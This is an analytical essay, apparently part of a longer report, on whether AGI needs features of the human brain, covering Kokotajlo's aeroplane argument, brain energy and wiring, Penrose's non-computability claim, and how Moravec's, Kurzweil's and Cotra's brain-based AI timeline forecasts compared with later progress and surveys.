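Kokotajlo's main example is the aeroplane. In the late 1800s, a sceptic could have listed many things that birds did and machines couldn't, such as flapping, soaring for hours and steering through gusts. Nobody fully understood how birds did them. Aeroplanes turned out not to need most of these abilities, and they still use far more energy than birds.

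Kokotajlo guessed that the real obstacle to powered flight had been the power an engine produced for its weight. He checked the Wright brothers' engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and then had an assistant collect figures for other engines. The ratio had improved steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with birds. The data have gaps, since they include the muscles of only one bird species and most of the steam figures are for whole locomotives. But Kokotajlo made his guess before he had the data, which makes the result more impressive than a pattern found afterwards.

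The Wrights' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, which is roughly 110 watts per kilogram. The engine of Samuel Langley, their main American rival, produced 52 horsepower from about 94 kilograms, or around 410 watts per kilogram. Langley's aircraft still crashed into the Potomac twice that autumn, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew, so a powerful engine was clearly not enough on its own.

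This is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim that more power makes a working design easier to find. He accepts that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times as strong. But he probably underrates how much understanding is still needed. He described a craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity to show how crude a design could be with a strong enough engine. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't keep such a craft stable.

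### Does AGI need the brain's energy efficiency?

According to Kokotajlo, anyone who cites a feature of the brain as a reason to expect slow progress has to show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't work out how to provide it soon after their networks match the brain in size and training.

In a data centre, a machine that replaces someone who costs $25 an hour could draw about 15,000 times as much power as a brain before its electricity alone cost more than the worker, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. For Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power, H100s running at full speed would cost this much to power:

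| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | Power for the chips alone | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (central estimate) | 0.7 kilowatts | 6 cents |
| 10¹⁷ (top of the main range) | 71 kilowatts | $6 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to be too little) | 714 megawatts | $57,000 |

Real systems would need more power because of the memory wall. Even so, whether AGI is affordable depends on efficiency only if AGI needs far more computing than Carlsmith's main range.

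A robot that has to run its own computation on a battery does need to be efficient. Cutting a machine's power use from 20 kilowatts to 200 watts would require a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which would take about 14 years at the usual improvement of 40% a year. That is within the 207-fold gain that Ho and colleagues think silicon has left, if memory improves as fast as arithmetic. The need for efficiency could therefore delay intelligent robots by many years, but there is little reason to think it will prevent them permanently.

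#### Fusion and jet fuel

Flight is one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. He would like a study of other inventions with a counterpart in nature. Nuclear fusion points the other way. The Sun shows that fusion can produce power, and physicists have known since the 1950s which temperatures and densities a reactor must reach, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity. The Sun works because it is enormous. Its gravity holds the hot gas together, and its volume makes up for a core that releases only about as much heat per cubic metre as a compost heap. An existence proof is less useful when it depends on something engineers can't copy. The brain is small, but it consists of cells that build and repair themselves, which no factory can make from scratch.

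It is also unclear which quantity in AI corresponds to engine power. Kokotajlo suggests a network's size and training time, but he doesn't defend that choice in the essay.

Aeroplanes could be wasteful because fuel was cheap, and a further objection is that thinking may have no equivalent to cheap fuel. Jet fuel holds only slightly more energy per kilogram than the fat a migrating bird burns, but an airline can buy it by the tonne. Cheap electricity plays the same role for AI. The objection is stronger for experience, which is often slow or expensive to get, so sample efficiency passes Kokotajlo's tests more easily than energy efficiency does.

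### Which of the brain's limits do machines share?

A feature of the brain is a better guide for engineers if it evolved in response to a problem that machines also have.

| Feature of the brain | Limit that helps explain it | Does a data centre face that limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on 20 watts | The food an animal can find | Only as a cost |
| Weighs about 1.4 kilograms | Birth, and a skull that the neck has to carry | No |
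| Does many things at once, in few steps | Neurons need about 10 milliseconds per step | No, a chip's step takes less than a billionth of a second |
| Learns from one lifetime | Animals die | Partly, since copies can pool what they learn |
| Has few long connections | Wiring takes up space and slows signals | Yes |

The energy available from food severely limited brain size. Herculano-Houzel has estimated that people would have to eat for more than nine hours a day to support their brains and bodies on an ape's raw diet. She credits cooking, which makes food easier to digest, with removing this limit.

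The wiring row is the most instructive, because communication also dominates the energy use of chips. The brain's white matter consists of long fibres that connect distant regions. *Evolution of the human brain* reports that in mammals with folded brains, white matter volume grows as the 1.28 power of brain volume, so a brain ten times as large has about nineteen times as much. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, however, compared 14 primate species whose brains differ up to 350-fold in size and found that larger brains have sparser long-range connections and longer communication paths.

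Distance also delays signals in the brain. A signal takes more than 15 milliseconds to cross between the two halves of the human brain through the thinnest fibres at the front. Light in an optical cable crosses a 100-metre data hall in half a microsecond, 30,000 times faster, though switches add some delay. Engineers can therefore keep most communication local, as the brain does, without limiting a machine to the brain's size or speed.

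### Was the human brain enlarged or redesigned?

People who hope to reach AGI by enlarging present models have more reason for optimism if human intelligence came from enlarging an ordinary primate brain than if it required a redesign.

Herculano-Houzel argues that size matters. She counts neurons by dissolving brains into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Primates stand out for how tightly their neurons are packed. She estimates that a rodent brain with as many neurons as ours would weigh about 35 kilograms.

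Primates also use wiring sparingly. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that with similar numbers of cortical neurons, primates have less white matter than rodents and connect a smaller fraction of their neurons through it. Using the exponents that a later review takes from this work, a tenfold increase in neurons would increase white matter about 12-fold in a primate and about 100-fold in a rodent.

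That review, by Werbos and Wack (2026) in *Beyond scaling*, makes the case for redesign. It divides mammal brains into rodent, primate, human and cetacean (whale and dolphin) types, and argues that no lineage moved from one type to the next "by adding more of the same". The best evidence for a distinct human type comes from a 2021 study of ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical signals, in one kind of cortical neuron. In nine of the ten species studied, larger neurons had proportionally denser channels, so a given volume of cortex could carry the same total current whatever the animal's size. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this rule predicts. Werbos and Wack suggest that humans use the saved energy for long-range connections.

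The difference in channels has been measured, but the idea that it made people intelligent is a conjecture. The difference is compatible with Herculano-Houzel's finding that neurons use similar amounts of energy across species, since a large neuron with few channels could use about as much energy as a small one with many.

Comparisons between species suggest that neuron count alone does not determine intelligence. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Pilot whales are a stronger counterexample because they have about 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice as many as people. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* nevertheless argues that intelligence depends heavily on the number of neurons, and points out that AI models also improve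 with more weights. Together, the evidence suggests that size matters a great deal when comparing versions of one good design, but much less when comparing different designs.

Werbos and Wack compare the primate strategy to AI models that use sparse attention and mixtures of experts. The comparison is loose because attention requires more computation as a text gets longer, while white matter requires more resources as a brain gets larger. Settling the debate either way would leave the main question about AI open. Even if evolution only had to enlarge the primate plan, engineers would still have to find out whether the transformer is an equally good plan to enlarge.

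The brain's structure also accounts for only part of what people can do. Werbos and Wack point out that people with modern anatomy have existed for about 200,000 years, but writing has existed for only about 5,000. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, although brains had no time to evolve. Much human ability therefore comes from accumulated culture, and language models learn from a large part of that culture.

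### Why our own existence is a biased sample

Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that since evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify a flaw in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't tell which case is true just from the fact that it evolved here.

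Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and have to guess how the coin landed.

- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from the people who exist. Heads would certainly put you in the first ten rooms, while tails would do so only one time in a hundred, so heads is 100 times as likely.
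- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours theories with more people in them. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the advantage of heads. The odds are even.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because that view implies far more observers like us. Many people find it hard to accept that the assumption favours this view almost regardless of the evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence has to come from events that observers would not be guaranteed to see.

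Intelligence has evolved several times outside our own line of ancestry. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses also evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants became intelligent separately from us too. *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals. Evolution therefore didn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to animals as intelligent as crows.

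This leaves several gaps. Nervous systems may have been a lucky accident, since all these animals inherited them from a shared ancestor. A crow's brain may also use methods that could never extend to human-level thought. And no other species has reached human-level intelligence, whereas flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. That may be because the first species to reach it takes over the planet and prevents others from following.

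The timing of evolution on Earth also suggests that intelligence probably required only a few hard steps, meaning steps that would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires n hard steps in a row, then among planets where it evolves, the chance that it appears within the first fraction f of the habitable period is about fⁿ. On Earth it took about 4.5 billion years out of perhaps 5.6 billion, so f is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing as early as we did is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With a hundred, it is about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

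That result suggests that evolution probably didn't need a long run of extremely improbable events to change the ape brain, whether it enlarged the brain or redesigned it. But a step that takes evolution 100 million years doesn't count as hard in this model, and engineers might still fail to reproduce it for decades. The model also can't detect dead ends, in which an early kind of nervous system spreads everywhere and prevents a better one from evolving.

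Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the bias weakens the argument from evolution but does not defeat it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets their paper the same way. Their paper supports the view that AGI is feasible, but it does not predict when AGI will arrive. Engineers also could not simply rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The low end is several billion times the capacity of today's largest AI site, although a well-designed search could need far less computing power.

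### Does intelligence depend on living tissue?

Most philosophers accept that different physical systems can have the same mental states, a principle called multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as a rare point of agreement in the field, though it has critics. If the principle is true, a belief or a plan depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of.

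The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that the view of thought as independent of its material neglects energy. Real information processing requires energy, and how a system gets and uses energy depends on its material. He concluded that information processing, and therefore thought, depends on its material too. A computer and a brain might carry out the same abstract steps, but one may be too slow or use too much energy to be useful.

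Thagard is right that the material a computation runs on affects its speed and cost, but its result can be the same on different materials. His argument supports the claim that some materials would make AGI unaffordable or late. It gives no reason to think that AGI is impossible on silicon. Thagard himself accepted that AI might succeed by methods unlike those of the brain.

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, extends the argument by asking whether anyone could feasibly reproduce everything the brain does in a very different material. She compares two ways to signal with a forearm. A digital code uses two positions, up and down, and carries one bit. A code that uses the exact angle carries far more, but it relies on the way an arm moves and would be hard to transfer to a flag or a candle. Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, so they probably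 use every property of living cells that can carry information, including the shapes of molecules. A description that leaves out the chemistry would then miss much of what the brain does, but simulating the chemistry would require too much computation.

This is a good argument that software can't copy a brain with little computation. Its weak point is that Chirimuuta leaves others to estimate how much computation simulating the chemistry would take. The argument also has little bearing on AGI if the term means a machine that can do people's cognitive work. She concludes that "human-like AGI" is not feasible on digital hardware, but she defines the term to include consciousness and understanding, produced by approximating the brain's own methods. She allows that artificial networks may already have an "alien" kind of intelligence. If such an intelligence could do nearly all human cognitive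 work, and learn new work, it would still be an AGI.

### Penrose and non-computable thought

The physicist Roger Penrose makes a stronger claim, that human understanding does something no computer can do, however much computing power it has. If he is right, digital chips could never produce that understanding.

His argument develops one that the philosopher John Lucas published in 1961, and it starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. In outline:

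1. Take any machine M that judges mathematical statements, never makes a mistake and may answer "I don't know".
2. From M's program, construct a statement that amounts to "M will never affirm this statement".
3. If M affirmed it, the statement would be false and M would have made a mistake. So M never affirms it.
4. The statement is therefore true. People can see this, but M can't affirm it.

Penrose concludes that people's mathematical insight can't come from a program. In his *Foreword* (2012) to a book on nature as computation, he adds that natural selection could hardly have given our ancestors a program for advanced mathematics, since it would have been no use to them.

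One reply is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, applies it to Penrose. Penrose can't affirm "Penrose will never affirm this statement" without contradicting himself, though other people, or an AI program, easily could. This shows only that nobody can consistently affirm certain statements about themselves.

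The argument also assumes a machine that never makes mistakes, but people often make them. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which is sympathetic to Penrose, states his 1994 conclusion more carefully: mathematicians don't use a method that they could know to be sound. They could still be using a program that is sometimes wrong, or one whose soundness they can't establish. Natural selection could have produced a general ability to reason, with advanced mathematics as a by-product.

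Recent mathematics makes Penrose's limit look unimportant in practice. His example was Goodstein's theorem, a result about sequences of whole numbers that people can see is true although the standard axioms of arithmetic can't prove it. But a computer can prove it by using stronger axioms, as human mathematicians do. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had several programs verify every step. Gödel's theorem still applies to any such system, but it evidently doesn't prevent computers from doing some of the hardest mathematics people have attempted.

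De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, which this one doesn't. That is a reasonable demand of mathematics as a human activity, but it isn't evidence that the machine failed to establish the result.

#### Quantum effects in the brain

Penrose's argument also depends on a physical process in the brain that no computer could imitate. He notes that the equations of classical and quantum physics seem computable, so he looks to new physics that would link gravity to the collapse of quantum states. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

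Quantum states of this kind last only while they are isolated from their surroundings. In a warm, wet brain, collisions with nearby particles destroy them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a quantum state in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A neuron's ten-millisecond step is 100 billion times longer.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated coherence times of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which are still at least a hundred times too short. They reached 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds only by assuming that the surrounding material turns into a gel that orders the water and shields the microtubules. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) also disputes that Tegmark's result settles the matter, and argues that some theory involving quantum collapse must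 be right.

Even long-lasting quantum states in the brain would not be enough to support Penrose's theory. An ordinary quantum computer can solve some problems much faster than a digital one, but it can't compute anything that a digital computer couldn't eventually compute. His theory also requires the states to collapse in a non-computable way, and there is no good evidence for either the long-lasting states or this kind of collapse in the brain.

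### Intelligence without consciousness

Some arguments about the brain's material concern experience, not ability. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends, and that it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. That could be true even if AGI is built on ordinary chips, because AGI is defined by the work a system can do. Even if simulating a brain no more produces experience than simulating a storm makes things wet, a simulated chess player still makes real chess moves.

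Penrose rejects this separation. He thinks that understanding affects what a mind can do and that it requires awareness. On his view, an unconscious machine should eventually fail at some kind of work that people can do. His best candidate for such work was mathematics.

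## How have forecasts based on the brain fared?

If ordinary computers can do the brain's work, estimating how much computing that work takes might show when machines will catch up. Forecasters have tried this since the 1980s. Some predicted hardware progress well, but a computer as fast as a brain turned out to be far from AGI. The most careful attempt, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" of 2020, gave a date around 2050, which many forecasters now think is too late. Its largest error was in estimating how fast AI methods improve, which had little to do with the brain.

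### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both milestones came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that reached that speed for about $5 million, and by 2020 a $500 graphics card was twice as fast. Moravec had raised his estimate to 10¹⁴, which he expected cheap machines to match in the 2020s. Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 came close in 2022, at 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

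In 2003, nobody knew how to make the Virginia Tech machine think. Moravec hadn't predicted that anyone would by then. He expected robots with human intelligence to become common within fifty years, or by about 2038.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2023. At the RTX 4090's price, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³ in 32-bit arithmetic, which is 400 times less, or 4 × 10¹⁴ in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 50 times less. He based his date for human-level AI on this hardware forecast. That date has been 2029 since 1999 and is now close to many other forecasts, so it may still prove right even though the hardware forecast was wrong.

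### How Cotra's model works

Moravec compared the brain with a computer running a finished program, but training that program takes far more computing than running it. Cotra (2020), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing needed for training in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

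Cotra started with a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate. She assumed that AI designs of 2020 were about ten times less efficient, so a transformative model would need 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of work at human speed. Judging by the ratio of computation to weights in existing networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, some 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. Her formula for training it was:

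Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, and P is the number of weights. K × P^α is the number of examples the model needs to learn from, which Cotra extrapolated from existing networks. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values in one of her worked examples, this number is 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about two examples per weight.

H is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it. H is very short for predicting text but might be years for learning to run a company. With an H of 32 seconds, the formula gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra used wide ranges for the inputs instead of single values, and her median for short horizons was 10³¹ FLOP.

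She called H her biggest source of uncertainty. It might be years, because a transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to tell which brains learned better. It might also be minutes. A model can imitate experts, people can reward promising early steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges for H, and added three anchors that rely on other biological quantities:

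| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's first 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | H is between 1 second and 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, with H in years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | H is between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | H is between 12 days and 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
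| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

A brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models learn much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She then raised her median estimate of the training compute needed to 10²⁸ FLOP, reasoning that if a much smaller training run were enough, some company would already have paid for it.

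For evolution, she assumed 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm (10⁴ FLOP/s), over 10¹⁶ seconds. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Their upper limits, 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, are close to her total. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the world the animals lived in.

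#### From computation to a date

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so training the medium-horizon model would have cost $300 quadrillion. Epoch AI summarises the three trends that Cotra expected to close the gap:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years.
- Better methods halve the computation needed every two to three years.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

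If the price of computation and the amount needed each halved ten times in the 25 years to 2045, the cost would fall about a millionfold, to $300 billion. That is less than 1% of US output in 2045 if the economy grows by 3% a year. At the same rates, the long-horizon model would take about fifteen years longer.

Combining all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

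### Kidneys, leaves and the efficiency penalty

Cotra based the tenfold penalty for artificial designs partly on rough estimates by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compared technology with nature. A dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over a week, to do the work of a kidney, which uses perhaps half a watt. A solar panel captures sunlight slightly more efficiently than a leaf, but takes about 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as went into making it. Overall, Christiano found that artificial devices typically need 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts.

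Cotra also compared AI models with animals. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, she judged that a program playing the video game StarCraft used about as much computing as a honeybee and was about as impressive. Alexander wondered what "impressive" could mean here.

In 2026 David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, made a criticism that Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. Most of the comparisons with nature had little to do with the AI methods of 2020, and would have given a similar penalty twenty years earlier or later. (Schneider-Joseph quotes a penalty of 2.5 orders of magnitude, but the model used about one.)

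He is right about the kidneys and leaves. AI methods became far more efficient in the decade before 2023, so a penalty for inefficient AI designs should have shrunk a lot, while dialysis machines hardly changed. The comparison with animals did depend on the state of AI, but it was too vague to correct the error.

The mistake has a fairly small effect on the predicted date. In Cotra's model, making the penalty ten times larger multiplies the required training computation by about 100. At the rate AI has progressed since 2020, that would add about two years.

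### What the model got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's data. The key quantity is effective computation, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
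| Efficiency of AI methods | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective computation | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. But even the paper's rate amounts to only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

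The error has a large effect because it compounds. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10¹¹ times as much. Closing that gap takes 21 years at 3.6-fold annual growth but 11 at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Crox found a similar shift when he put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development: the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

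Compounding also explains why Cotra's strange collection of anchors distorted her forecast so little. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a 1,000-fold error about the brain moves the date by only three years. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes Cotra's result.

Recent training runs have begun to test the lowest anchors. If training computation has grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, as Epoch AI's newer estimate implies, the largest runs of 2026 use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods have improved threefold a year for six years, matching those runs with 2020 methods would take about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is 200 times the lifetime anchor, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected. The same figure is a fifth of the short-horizon anchor, which the largest runs could pass within a year. These figures could easily be wrong by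 a factor of ten, because estimates of algorithmic progress are so uncertain.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use resources so differently that knowing how much one uses doesn't help predict how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to tie its arrival to a particular number of FLOP.

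In his 2022 review, Alexander illustrates the problem by imagining a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space, measures it, and predicts that spaceships will arrive when shipyards can build something as big as the moon.

Yudkowsky also argued that if the present approach would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one sooner, making the calculation irrelevant. He also distrusted the date because forecasters often place AGI about thirty years ahead. Cotra's result was close to the median of 2052 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and about ten years earlier than the median in a survey of 352 AI experts. The forecasts could be similar because several methods led to the right answer, or because people adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable.

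Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for setting limits on the date. His defence has held up well for the late limit, since the model gave good reasons in 2020 to take AGI this century seriously. But the model did badly on the early limit, giving transformative AI only about an 8% chance by 2030.

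#### Alexander's defence and the reply

Alexander's 2026 essay defends the method but not the date it forecast. He argues that progress since 2020 has come from more computing and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. The new paradigm Yudkowsky envisioned has not appeared, and the nearest thing was reasoning models in 2024, which Alexander considers too small a change to count. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI well before 2050, because Yudkowsky's argument allowed for either a new approach or faster progress with the old one.

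He also credits other critics. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and singled out the forecast of algorithmic progress as weakly supported. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra used fixed values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency, which made the model overconfident. Using a range for each would have left more room for an early date.

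Critics of Alexander's defence replied that a rough estimate works only if each step is roughly right. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically gives an answer wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But if nobody understands how the brain's computation relates to an AI's, one of the guesses could be wrong by any amount, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. On this view, the use of an estimate based on the computing power of prehistoric worms is a reason to doubt the method's more sensible-looking anchors too.

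They also argued that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The faster progress of reasoning models on Epoch AI's index partly supports this argument, and Cotra's forecasting model had no variable for how long a trained model runs before answering. But reasoning models still use transformers and still benefit from more computing, so they were a smaller change than the switch from older networks to transformers.

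Alexander's argument against the short-horizon anchor confuses two kinds of horizon. He says that recent agents rule out the anchor because they can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds and are not AGI. But METR measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's H is the length of each training example. A model trained on short examples may be able to complete long tasks, as Cotra herself suggested.

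### What researchers believe about the present approach

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey as part of a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were from universities. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

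This is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling alone would lead to AGI, but respondents may have interpreted "current approaches" differently. Some may have included reasoning models and agents with tools, while others may have had only larger chatbots in mind. A person could also answer "unlikely" and still expect a new idea to bring AGI soon. The respondents were volunteers, and they answered before the models of 2026 existed.

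Survey forecasts of when AI will outperform people can change quickly. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. These are nearly the same achievement, so the forecasts are a poor guide to when it will happen.

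Specialist AI forecasters now give much earlier dates. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow development a great deal. Until this update, even the author who expected such AI soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Another forecasting group, Sentinel, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported in November.

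These forecasts depend much less on biology. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has praised the structure of Cotra's model but replaced her biological estimates with his own. His group's latest change is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is more relevant than the brain's synapse count, but it comes from a single company and depends on the speed-up continuing. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a group that forecasts it, just as people who study alternatives to language models may be more likely to doubt scaling.

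### Would a new paradigm take long?

Even if the doubters in the AAAI survey are right, AGI could still be close. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, May 2026) argues that people who think AGI needs a new paradigm often assume, without giving a reason, that finding one will take decades.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the median wait for an advance on that scale is sixteen years.

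The rule assumes that today is equally likely to fall at any point between one advance and the next. If t years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within r years is:

r / (t + r)

For the transformer, the chance within three years is 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. The same formula gives the rest of this table, counting from 2026:

| Chance that the advance has arrived | As big as the transformer | As big as deep learning |
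|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 75% | 2053 | 2074 |

Alexander emphasises the first row, because a 25% chance within three to five years is too large to ignore. That is a fair reply to anyone who is sure AGI is far away. But he also calls Lindy's law "a useful upper bound", which the last row contradicts, because the law also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years.

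The history of neural networks shows that the rule can't narrow the date of the next advance much. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1970 would have given a 93% chance of the next advance within 40 years, and it took all 40. Someone who applied it in 2009 would have given about a 2% chance of an advance in the next year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. People who apply the rule near the beginning or end of a long wait will always be surprised like this, so these cases don't refute it.

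The answer also depends on which advances count. Alexander also lists chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) and reasoning models (2024) as landmarks. For an advance on the scale of reasoning models, the rule would give a median wait of only two years. The rule also estimates only when the next big advance will come, and that may not be the one AGI requires. If AGI requires two or three, the wait will be longer.

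Alexander expects the search to go faster than the rule predicts, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI systems will increasingly help them. This is plausible, though easy discoveries may run out. AI may also help least with finding new ideas, where help matters most, since even the best models tended to reuse existing ideas in Epoch AI's tests.

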